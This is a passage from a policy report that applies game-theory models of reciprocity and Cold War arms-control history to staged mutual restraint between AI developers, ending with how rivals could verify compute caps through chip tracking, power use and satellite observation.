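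The unconditional part is necessary because two developers that had made no cuts and only matched each other would never start cutting. The matching rate also has to be below one. If both developers matched each other's cuts in full and added 10 per cent, neither could stop before it had cut everything.

If each developer sees only half of the other's cut, it matches 0.4 of the true cut instead of 0.8. Both then stop at about 17 per cent, because 10 + 0.4 × 16.7 ≈ 16.7. Both are following the rule honestly, but each thinks the other has cut only about 8 per cent.

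| Share of each cut that the other side sees | Where both stop | Value of the other side's response to a cut that costs 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | 2.28 |
| 90% | 36% | 2.05 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.71 |
| 50% | 17% | 1.14 |

The last column shows whether a selfish developer would want to make the cuts. A cut that lowers its payoff by 2 brings a matching cut the next month, which raises its payoff by 0.8 × 0.95 × 3 = 2.28 if the other developer sees all of the first cut. If the other developer sees less than about 88 per cent of it, the first developer loses more than it gains. The developers would therefore reach even 17 per cent only if they followed the rule for some reason other than self-interest.

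The parties usually don't know how much of each other's cuts they miss. If they knew they saw only half, they could correct for it by doubling what they saw. But if a developer's cuts were easier to see than its rival believed, doubling them could give the developer twice the response it deserved.

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, proposed a different rule, for countries that have agreed how much each should cut its greenhouse gas emissions. A country that falls short has to cut more in the next period, and the others have to cut less. Each country's new obligation is

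target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall).

Suppose three countries each have a target of 30, the factor is 1.5, and one country cuts only 24. Its shortfall is 6 and the average shortfall is 2, so it must cut 36 in the next period while the others cut 27 each. The total is still 90. If all three comply, each target returns to 30 in the period after that.

When one party falls short under a matching rule, the other cuts less as well, and both lose. After a shortfall, both would gain by overlooking it, so a potential cheat may doubt that its rival will carry out the punishment. Heitzig and colleagues' rule benefits the parties that impose the punishment, because they cut less while the total stays the same. The researchers contrast this with the Kyoto Protocol, which required a country to make up 1.3 times its shortfall but did not reduce the others' obligations. Total cuts would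 then exceed the best level, giving the countries a reason to renegotiate.

The proof that no country or group gains by deviating assumes, among other things, that an extra unit of cuts costs every country the same, as it would if they could trade emission permits, and that everyone learns after each period exactly what each country contributed. Equal gaps in what two developers see of each other's cuts would not change their targets. If each had a target of 50 per cent and a factor of 1 but saw only half of the other's cut, both would appear to be 25 points short, so neither would be further short than the average. A real shortfall would also look half as large, so they would need to double the factor to deter it.

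The rule does more damage when one side's cuts are easier to see than the other's. If A's cuts are fully visible and B's only half visible, the rule keeps adding to B's obligation until B must cut 67 per cent and A only 33. B then loses 1.33 a month from its own cuts and gains 1 from A's, so it would do better with no agreement. A developer that can't prove its cuts would have to leave even though it had complied throughout.

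### Tit for tat when mistakes happen

The best-known conditional rule is tit for tat. A party that follows it restrains itself in the first month and then copies what the other party did the month before. If neither makes a mistake, two parties following this rule restrain themselves forever and each get 3 a month in the running example.

Suppose A races once by accident. B responds by racing the next month, when A has already gone back to restraint. A then races the month after in response, and the two keep alternating. Each gets 5 one month and 0 the next, an average of 2.5. A second mistake may restore mutual restraint, or it may leave both racing and getting 2 a month each until another mistake.

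In the long run both parties average 2.5, however rare the mistakes are. A's move this month is a copy of B's move last month, which was a copy of A's move the month before, and so on back to the start. Each copy has a small chance of being wrong. After enough copies, the original restraint no longer has any effect, and A is as likely to race as to restrain itself. The same is true of B, whose move comes from a separate chain of copies. All four combinations in the payoff table are therefore equally likely, and the average of 3, 0, 5 and 2 is 2.5.

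The error rate determines only how long this takes. If each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is still 2.89 after a year and 2.74 after three years. Parties who expect to deal with each other for only a few months may hardly notice the problem.

Generous tit for tat ends these feuds by sometimes forgiving. A party that follows it always restrains itself after the other party's restraint, and also after some of the other party's defections, chosen at random. The payoffs limit how often it can forgive without rewarding cheating. A cheater saves c = 2, and if the other party forgives with probability g, the cheater loses b = 3 the next month with probability 1 − g. Cheating brings no net gain on average if 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most one-third. With an error rate of 1 per cent, forgiving one time in three raises the long-run average payoff from 2.5 to 2.97. Even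 with an error rate of 10 per cent, the average is 2.79.

The parties can safely forgive less often when monitoring is weak. At δ = 0.95, the highest safe rate of forgiveness falls to about 30 per cent. If the parties also notice only 80 per cent of defections and have false alarms in 2 per cent of months, it is about 10 per cent. If they notice fewer than about 72 per cent of defections, tit for tat doesn't deter cheating even if they never forgive.

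Contrite tit for tat repairs mistakes in another way. A party that has raced by accident accepts one month of retaliation without retaliating in turn. In the example, A races by mistake in January, B races in February while A restrains itself, and both restrain themselves again in March. Over January and February, each party does 1 worse than it would have under mutual restraint.

Contrition works only if the parties agree about who made the mistake. Suppose A complied, but B misread a satellite image and thinks A raced. B races in retaliation, which it considers fair. A knows it complied, so it sees B's racing as unprovoked and retaliates. B then thinks A has broken the rules twice. Random forgiveness would eventually end this feud because it doesn't require either party to know how it started.

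However, a rival can exploit forgiveness by disguising deliberate cheating as accidents. If A forgave half of all defections instead of a third, B could race every month and average 3.5, while A would get only 1. Tit for two tats, a rule that punishes only after two defections in a row, is simpler to exploit. B can race every other month without ever being punished. B then averages 4 and A gets 1.5, which is less than A would get if both raced all the time.

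Small violations are the easiest to deny. If A's monthly estimates of B's computing power are usually wrong by about 5 per cent, A has to overlook differences of that size, and B can exceed its cap by 5 per cent every month. A running average over a year would shrink independent errors of 5 per cent to about 1.4 per cent, so a steady excess of 5 per cent would stand out. But averaging doesn't help if A keeps making the same error, for example because it never found one of B's buildings.

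### Tacit bargaining in arms races

Governments sometimes reciprocate without any agreement. George Downs and David Rocke called this tacit bargaining, in which a state tries to influence a rival through its actions rather than negotiation. They studied it using game theory and computer simulations in a 1987 article and in their book *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). The governments in their models are uncertain about what the rival has built and what it wants.

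These two kinds of uncertainty make each other worse. A government that sees its rival buy fewer missiles doesn't know whether the rival is offering restraint, has run short of money or has moved the work somewhere less visible. If the government responds with its own cut, the rival then has to interpret that cut.

Tit for tat does badly in these conditions because a government that misjudges its rival's latest purchases repeats the error in its own purchases. Ignoring small changes and responding only partly to large ones keeps an error from growing, but the rival may then not realise that its own conduct caused the response. Weapons programmes also take years, which adds to the delay between an action and the reply.

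In April 1964, Lyndon Johnson and Nikita Khrushchev announced on the same day that their countries would reduce production of nuclear material for weapons. They had been in contact beforehand, so the bargaining was partly explicit, but they signed no treaty and neither side could inspect the other's plants. Johnson said that American production of enriched uranium would fall by 40 per cent and of plutonium by 20 per cent, including earlier cuts. The United States was already producing more than its forces needed, so it gave up little by cutting. A promise with such a low c can hold with very little monitoring, so this case is weak evidence that either government would have made a larger sacrifice on the same terms.

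### How people reciprocate when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people deal with mistakes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their 384 subjects played at Harvard in anonymous pairs, and after each round the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight. Players learned when their own choice had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's move, not whether the partner had intended it.

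Cooperating always took 2 points from the player and gave the partner 3 to 8 points, depending on the session. The lowest benefit gives the same b and c as the running example. With so many errors, the only equilibrium at that benefit is for both players to always defect. Cooperative equilibria exist at the three higher benefits.

| | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
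| Cooperated in the first round | 54% | 75% | 79% | 76% |
| Cooperated, all rounds | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | 17% or 29% | 63% | 67% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 15% | 18% | 33% | 32% |

The figures come from each subject's last four games. The paper gives both 17 and 29 per cent for one entry. Cooperation rose sharply from the first column to the second, where it first becomes possible in equilibrium, and much less after that.

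Errors made people more patient with their partners. At the highest benefit, 42 per cent overlooked a first defection when there were no errors, compared with 77 per cent when one move in sixteen went wrong and 66 per cent when one in eight did. Many subjects said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. The lower error rate did not visibly reduce cooperation, which was 82 per cent compared with 78 per cent without errors, but cooperation fell to 59 per cent at the higher rate.

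Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that only 6 to 9 per cent of subjects used plain tit for tat in the three versions of the game with cooperative equilibria. Strategies that waited for two or three defections before punishing were far more common, and lenient strategies as a whole made up about 60 per cent. When the benefit of cooperation was highest, the lenient strategy tit for two tats would have earned an average of 29.7 points a game against the mix of strategies that people used, compared with 21.0 for always defecting. When the benefit was lowest, always defecting earned the most.

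Players could have exploited this leniency. At the highest benefit, defecting in the first round and then following tit for two tats would have earned 0.2 per cent more than any strategy that people were using. A similar strategy would have gained about 5 per cent when b/c was 2. Hardly anyone tried these strategies. Students playing for about $22 over ninety minutes may not have had time to discover them, but a company or government with analysts and years to plan would probably find them.

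Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's catalogue of replications. The result applies to rivals who can see what the other did but not why, and developers who can't see into each other's data centres know less than that.

### A model of voluntary safety pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts et al., 2022) applies conditional pledges to a race between AI developers. In its model, two developers race to complete a series of steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and move s times as fast. Skipping them carries a risk p of a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained.

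Whether anyone needs to intervene depends on this risk. When an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast, both developers are better off if both skip the precautions, provided p is below about 33 per cent. If p is above about 78 per cent, developers tend to take the precautions without any pledge. Between these figures, both would be better off if both took the precautions, but competition pushes them towards skipping them.

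Before the race starts, the two developers can pledge to take safety precautions, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. If only one offers to pledge, neither takes the precautions. If a developer makes the pledge and breaks it, its rival or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows it down. A rival that imposes the penalty also slows itself somewhat. A developer that openly refuses to pledge faces no penalty.

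Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. When the risk was low, developers who openly refused to pledge took over. At the lower end of the middle range of risk, most developers pledged, kept their word and punished those who didn't. At higher risks, most worked safely without pledging. Punishing all unsafe work did worse. If punishment was effective and took little from the punisher, it suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited everyone. If punishment was weak, voluntary pledges produced more safety in the middle range than punishment without pledges, although some developers broke their pledges.

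Under the model's definition of safety, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed the public, unsafe work could be undesirable even at a low p, and letting developers opt out would look much less attractive.

The model's payoffs also include no chance that a broken pledge goes unnoticed. In one version, punishment reduces a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. A simple calculation with these speeds shows that if the punisher notices only a quarter of the unsafe steps, the cheater averages 1.25 and the punisher about 0.93, so the cheater still wins the race. The punisher would have to notice more than 71 per cent of the unsafe steps to finish first.

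## Opening with a unilateral move

If two developers each cut back only after the other does, neither will start, so one has to act before it gets anything in return. A conditional pledge avoids the risk of acting alone, but a rival learns little from it, because a developer that plans to cheat can make the same pledge without giving anything up.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for making the first move, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

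### Osgood's method

Osgood saw the arms race as a series of unilateral moves, in which each side answered the other's new weapons with more of its own, and he wanted to reverse the process. *Unilateral Initiatives* also traces the arms race to unilateral acts rather than any international agreement.

A government using GRIT first announces that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps. Before each step, it states publicly what it will do and when. It invites the rival to respond but doesn't demand a response, and it lets the rival choose what form one takes. Then it carries out the step on schedule, whatever the rival has said. The steps should be easy for the rival to check. They should come from different fields, such as weapons, trade and science, so that the government doesn't become dangerously weak in any one of them.

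If the rival responds, the government takes larger steps. If it doesn't, the government keeps taking low-risk steps for a while. The government keeps the means to retaliate throughout. If the rival takes advantage, for example by seizing territory, the government resists just enough to restore the previous position and then resumes its steps. Osgood thought nuclear weapons made this possible, because a country that could still destroy an attacker could safely give up a base or a series of tests.

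The rules are meant to make each step hard to misread. A government that announces a step in advance can't easily be suspected of acting by accident, and a rival can respond to an invitation without seeming to give in to a threat. But advance notice also gives both sides time to rush through the activity they are about to limit. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 began with a conditional Soviet announcement, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that it became firm only seven months later, after many hurried tests.

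A party following Osgood's GRIT rules is more patient than one playing tit for tat, because to be believed it accepts that some of its restraint will go unanswered.

### What a first move can prove

While Osgood hoped to change how rivals felt about each other, the political scientist Andrew Kydd asked what a calculating rival could reasonably conclude from a first move. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he modelled states that don't know whether the other side is trustworthy or would exploit them. A costly signal can reassure the other side if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, but a move that an exploiter would also make doesn't show that a state is trustworthy.

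The running example shows how large a first move might have to be. (The arithmetic is original to this report.) Suppose Developer A starts a pause that Developer B can see, and B then joins. If A is honest, it loses 2 a month by pausing, as before, and the bargain is worth 20 to it from the month B joins. If A is an exploiter, it loses 3 a month by pausing and gains only 3 from B's restraint, so a mutual pause is worth nothing to it. It wants B to pause while it secretly races, which gains it 3 a month until B notices.

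If B is certain to notice a defection within the month, the exploiter can gain only 3. It would first have to pause openly for a month, losing 3, and the gain would come a month later, so it wouldn't pause. If B notices only a quarter of defections, the exploiter can expect to gain about 10.4. It would pause for three months to get that, so B could conclude that A was honest only if A paused for four months or more.

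| Chance per month that B notices later cheating (q) | What an exploiter gains once B joins | Shortest opening pause an exploiter would not copy | Chance of a reply that an honest A needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 month | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 2 months | 22% |
| 0.25 | 10.4 | 4 months | 46% |
| 0.15 | 15.6 | 5 months | 58% |

The last column shows how likely B must be to reply for an honest A to gain on average by opening with a pause of that length, assuming B either replies honestly or doesn't reply at all. With good monitoring, A can open with a short pause that gives up fairly little, even if it expects B to ignore it. A has to give up far more before B has reason to believe it when monitoring is poor, so it should open with a pause only if B is quite likely to reply.

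A smaller step limits the loss but is weaker evidence that A is sincere. Suppose q is 0.25 and A pauses only a tenth of its work for four months. An exploiter making the same move would lose about 1.1, and it would accept that loss if B then paused completely. But if B also paused only a tenth of its work, the exploiter would gain about 0.85, which is less than it lost. A small first move can therefore justify a small reply. Osgood's rule that steps should grow only when the rival responds follows the same logic, though a patient cheat can still wait for the larger steps, as it can under any schedule that starts small.

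All this depends on B seeing the opening pause. If A only has to announce a pause, an exploiter can make the same announcement and keep racing, giving up nothing. If B has a 25 per cent chance of detecting defection each month, the exploiter has about a 32 per cent chance of going undetected for four months. Rivals with poor monitoring therefore need an opening move that is much easier to observe than the later conduct they will have to take on trust.

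The first move also has to involve a real sacrifice. An exploiter whose next training run couldn't begin for four months anyway would lose nothing by pausing until then. The same question of whether the company gives anything up arises about two possible first moves by AI companies in 2026, Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's disclosure.

### GRIT in the laboratory

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an early test of Osgood's proposal in 1968. Their subjects played a game modelled on an arms race. Each player decided how many missiles to convert into factories. Both did well if both disarmed, but a player who kept more missiles than the other gained while the other lost. Some subjects played each other, while others unknowingly played a programmed opponent. One program matched the subject's last move, and another disarmed slightly more than the subject had. In some versions, players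 could announce their moves beforehand, and the programs always announced theirs truthfully.

Subjects cooperated more with the programmed opponents than real players did with each other, and honest announcements helped. But going slightly further than the subject was not clearly better than matching the subject. The experiment therefore supports reciprocity and honesty more firmly than it supports Osgood's unrequited concessions.

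The social psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT in a series of prisoner's dilemma experiments from the 1970s onwards. In a 1978 study with Michael Collins, subjects played alone or in groups of three against a programmed opponent. An opponent that followed GRIT, announcing its cooperative intentions and then acting on them, drew more cooperation than one that played tit for tat or cooperated half the time. Groups responded just as well as individuals, which has some relevance to governments. In 1983 Lindskold and colleagues found that GRIT also increased cooperation among people who had tended to compete.

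Another experiment tested how an opponent's earlier retaliation affects responses to its later promises. Subjects penalised a programmed opponent, which retaliated to varying degrees and then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Subjects who had met retaliation equal to their own penalties cooperated more at first than those who had met retaliation of 5 or 20 points. The difference soon disappeared, presumably because the opponent never punished anyone for exploiting its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated at all did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally. The experiment therefore gave only weak support to Osgood's insistence on keeping the means to retaliate, though the opponent did not use those means when subjects exploited its promises.

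In all these experiments, the conciliatory opponent was sincere, so the subjects never had to tell a sincere initiative from an exploiter's imitation of one, the central difficulty in Kydd's model. They could also see every move as soon as the round ended. GRIT combines announcements, honesty and extra cooperation, so a comparison with tit for tat doesn't show which of them caused the difference in results. And because the first move came from a computer program with nothing to lose, the results don't show whether a real party would be willing to go first.

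Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model directly in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, examining whether well-meaning players could find signals costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. They found strong support for the direction of the effects Kydd predicted. This is better evidence for costly reassurance than the GRIT experiments provide, but a laboratory experiment cannot establish how large a government's first move has to be.

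### Kennedy's test suspension, June 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also praised the Russian people's achievements and acknowledged their losses in the Second World War. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called the months that followed "the Kennedy experiment" and treated them as a real-world test of ideas like Osgood's.

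In Etzioni's account, the Soviet Union responded quickly to Kennedy's speech. Its press printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev welcomed it and said that his country would stop producing strategic bombers. Each government dropped an objection to something the other wanted at the United Nations. On 20 June they agreed to set up a direct "hot line" between their capitals, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In October Kennedy approved the sale of wheat to the Soviet Union, and both governments supported a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

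The exchange slowed that autumn, before Kennedy's assassination in November. Etzioni thought the initiatives ran into trouble because they had worked too well. By his account, the administration thought public hopes were rising too fast, West Germany and other allies objected, and an election year was approaching.

The two sides' promises differed in how easily the other could check them. An atmospheric test was hard to hide, so Kennedy could safely make American restraint depend on Soviet restraint, but nobody inspected the Soviet bomber factories. The Soviet government also held back its propaganda, which Washington could follow every day. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, found that when the United States resumed underground tests almost immediately after signing the treaty, Soviet media did not attack the tests until 12 October.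 Soviet news agencies apparently had orders not to publish a protest by the president of the World Peace Council, normally a Soviet ally.

The sequence doesn't prove that the speech caused the treaty. Negotiations were already under way, and *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, sent in April, had tried to clear up what Kennedy thought was an honest misunderstanding about inspections. Kennedy announced in the speech that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, so Khrushchev had agreed to them before he heard about the suspension. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both leaders a strong reason to reduce the danger of war.

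Neither side gave up much at first. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962 and still had the results to study. Etzioni acknowledged that the first steps involved little risk, and that the Soviet Union may have been about to stop building the bombers anyway. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 had significantly advanced warhead design. Moscow may also have believed that it was ahead in high-yield weapons and wanted to prevent further American tests.

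However, the Soviet Union had rejected a Western offer of a test ban that exempted underground tests in August 1962, less than a year before it accepted one. Its technical interests had not changed enough in that time to explain the reversal on their own. The missile crisis could explain it just as well as the speech could, and their effects are hard to separate because both encouraged the Soviet Union to accept a ban.

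### The production cuts of 1964

The parallel cuts in nuclear material that the superpowers announced in April 1964 also started with a unilateral move. In January, Smith (1964) reported in *LBJ will cut budget, nuclear output* that Johnson had ordered a 25 per cent cut in enriched uranium output, closed four plutonium reactors and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same.

More than three months of private messages followed. Johnson suggested that the United States might accept inspection of plants it had closed, but the Soviet reply on 2 March did not mention the idea. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* records that the Soviet ambassador, when asked, cited the traditional policy of "no inspection without actual disarmament". A week later Johnson proposed a joint announcement, and his advisers grew concerned when Khrushchev was slow to answer.

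The parallel announcements on 20 April were far from equal. Johnson gave percentages for both materials, and the new uranium cuts were to take four years, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev had told him that the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors, but he gave no figure for uranium-235. He intended to decide that amount himself, taking into account the production of all NATO countries.

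Neither government could measure what the other was doing. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) describes an American study from 1960, which estimated that nearly 370 people would have to monitor a single uranium plant to establish a reasonable suspicion that it was diverting 0.5 per cent of its output. The Soviet plants had no monitors in 1964. According to Realtime1960s' *LBJ Addresses AP Luncheon in New York*, the outside world didn't know how much Soviet production would fall even if the Soviet Union kept its promise.

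Khrushchev called the measure useful but limited, and said it was not disarmament. He thought "mutual example" could work elsewhere, and offered to reduce Soviet troops in East Germany if the United States withdrew some of its permanent forces from West Germany. That would have been a larger step of the kind Osgood had in mind, but nothing came of it. Bloomfield and colleagues found no further arms-control agreement, formal or informal, before Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October.

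The United States gave up little by making its cut. A few days after announcing it, Johnson described the materials as "unneeded", and the United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons altogether that year. Burr's documents show that in 1960 the Secretary of State put the American lead at ten to one, and that American plants were producing enough material for more than 7,000 weapons a year. In 1958 the CIA had suggested that a short unilateral halt in production could put pressure on Moscow.

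Soviet officials knew they were behind, so they had little reason to see the cut as a sacrifice. A hostile government with the same surplus would probably have made the same cut. In Kydd's terms, the cut therefore revealed little about American intentions, and it justified little more than the vague reply the Soviets gave.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92

George H. W. Bush made a much larger first move on 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow. He ordered the destruction of all American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield), of which there were more than 2,000. He also withdrew tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011) reports that he also took all strategic bombers and 450 long-range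 missiles off alert.

Bush was prepared to do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but he invited it to take similar steps and had telephoned Mikhail Gorbachev beforehand. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch (2018) describes Gorbachev as cautious but positive and reports that he let Bush publicly express optimism about the Soviet response. Bush therefore went first with less uncertainty about the reply than if he had acted without warning.

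Gorbachev replied on 5 October. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* lists his promises. The Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and remove tactical weapons from surface ships and multipurpose submarines. It would also put the warheads of its air-defence missiles into central storage and destroy some. In January 1992, a day after Bush announced further American cuts, Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed these promises for Russia and added to them.

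The reductions were far larger than anything in 1963 or 1964. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. According to Koch, the whole American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time in the country's history.

But other governments could observe the withdrawal of weapons more easily than their destruction. Governments that hosted American weapons knew when the weapons left. The newly independent Soviet republics could also tell that tactical weapons were leaving for Russia, and the last of these had left by May 1992. In Russia, the weapons went into closed storage sites and dismantling plants, where no foreign inspector could count them.

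Outsiders also didn't know how many tactical nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had built up. Estimates of the stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to more than 21,000. Yeltsin promised to destroy a third of the naval tactical weapons and half of some other types, but outsiders couldn't calculate how many weapons that meant without knowing the original totals. Russia could have destroyed thousands of weapons and still been unable to convince anyone that it had kept its promise.

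Doubts have persisted ever since. In 1996 Russian officials openly discussed reversing the promises in response to NATO's expansion. In 2004 an American assistant secretary of state said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its promises, particularly those on ground-based weapons, while Russia maintained that it had. Because the promises were political and included no inspections, neither government could settle the dispute.

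Bush's initiative followed some of Osgood's rules, since he announced it publicly, invited a reply and kept a nuclear force large enough for any retaliation. But he put most of what he had to offer into the first move rather than starting with a small concession and building up gradually, so the initiative's success gives little support to the gradual approach.

### Did each side want these steps anyway?

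Sceptics can explain all three cases without giving much credit to the first move. In 1963 both superpowers had recently finished large series of tests. In 1964 the United States had more nuclear material than it needed. By 1991 the Soviet army was leaving central Europe, and short-range weapons based in Germany would have exploded largely on German soil. The Reagan Vision's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* likewise attributes the American cuts to a belief that battlefield weapons were no longer necessary. Gorbachev had his own reason to collect such weapons quickly, because the Soviet Union was breaking up.

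Some of these promises may also have lasted without inspectors because keeping them meant giving up little. In the running example, deterring cheating requires noticing about one defection in ten if restraint means giving up 2 a month, but only about one in 270 if it means giving up 0.2.

The explanation works best for 1964 and is less complete for 1991. Bush was willing to act alone, but Gorbachev replied within eight days, and his reply covered many of the same types of weapon. Soviet fears about losing control of the weapons explain why Gorbachev wanted to withdraw them, but not fully why he did so at that moment and in that form. The American offer probably made it easier for him to overcome objections from his own military.

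A government may also want to take a step but hesitate to take it alone. In 1960, American defence leaders opposed ending the production of nuclear material, even though the United States was far ahead, because they wanted more of it for air-defence and anti-missile weapons. A rival's first move can weaken such objections at home. It can also save time. The START treaty took nine years to negotiate, with much of that time spent on verification, while both presidents announced their cuts to tactical nuclear weapons within days of each other.

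These cases are a biased sample, since people tend to write about the initiatives that rivals answered. Gorbachev made a less successful one in August 1985, when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times, and the Soviet Union gave up more the longer it lasted. Other countries could check that the halt was holding, at least for larger explosions, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site.

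The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the Soviet halt. American officials at first dismissed the halt as propaganda, since the Soviet Union had stepped up its testing beforehand. That objection weakened as the months passed, but the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing new weapons whether or not the Soviet Union was sincere. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after about eighteen months in which the United States had not joined the halt.

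## Compute caps in stages

A compute cap can limit the chips a party owns, the power its data centres can draw, the computation it uses in a single training run, or the total it uses for research. Rivals could apply any of these limits in stages, but they would detect a breach far more easily if it involved building a data centre than if it involved only the calculations run inside one.

### What a rival can see from outside

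Chips are easiest to count when they are new. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Anyone who can see these companies' records knows roughly how much AI hardware enters the market each year. But the US and China don't have equal access to company records. The US government can demand sales records from Nvidia but not from Huawei, which makes AI chips in China.

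Chips are harder to track once they have been sold. Of the 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Power is a better signal because large data centres produce heat that is hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside a small building stands out. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure is based on this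 single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Satellites can also see the substations and transmission lines that feed a large site. A party could bury the lines, but Scher and colleagues note that this would take a long time and that satellites would see the digging. Smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Even at large sites, heavy power use doesn't prove that a site is running AI, because cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW.

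A rival learns about training runs mainly from published models. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of training compute of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. But only some models have enough public data for a confident estimate, and a party that breaks a cap can keep its model private.

Research use is the hardest of the four to detect, because a developer can run experiments on the same chips that serve its customers.

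| What the cap limits | Signs visible without consent | What the rival can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips owned | Factory output, some sales records | Where many of the chips are |
| Data-centre power | Construction, substations, cooling plant, heat | Whether the machines run AI, and most sites below 10 MW |
| Computation per training run | Published models, after training ends | Runs whose models stay private |
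| Total use for research | Leaks and espionage | Almost everything else |

### Methods that need the rival's consent

Most proposals for checking AI agreements assume that the party being checked will cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to verify compliance: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper identifies only national intelligence as a method a state might be able to use unilaterally, and describes its effectiveness as unclear. It treats satellite images as a less robust supplement.

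Koopmanschap and Barten sort the physical methods by the access they require. A government can observe a rival by satellite without permission, but a rival with something to hide can deny the airspace access needed to fly aircraft or drones over a site and the cooperation from utilities needed to examine electricity records.

Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that unilateral methods can reveal broadly what a rival is doing, such as its investment in computing and power. But they doubt that cyberattacks and espionage can provide reliable, continuing knowledge of all the computations in a rival's data centres. They conclude that rules on such computations could not be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious work. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take only months to develop and install. Baker and colleagues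 are more cautious. They expect that until research makes substantial progress, parties could get around both these devices and features built into the chips.

Baker and colleagues also point out that a rational cheat will break whichever rule is hardest to check. The chance of detecting cheating under the whole agreement is therefore roughly the chance of detecting a breach of that rule. If a rival would notice a hidden data centre nine times in ten but a forbidden training run only one time in twenty, a party that wants to train a forbidden model will do it in a known data centre.

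### Hidden chips and hidden uses

Some chips are already outside any official count. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a cap may stockpile chips before it takes effect, as the nuclear powers hurried through tests before their moratorium. They may also refuse to let anyone count the chips at secret military sites.

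A large stockpile of chips would need a lot of power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might be able to power such a site without connecting it to the grid, which a private company could hardly do.

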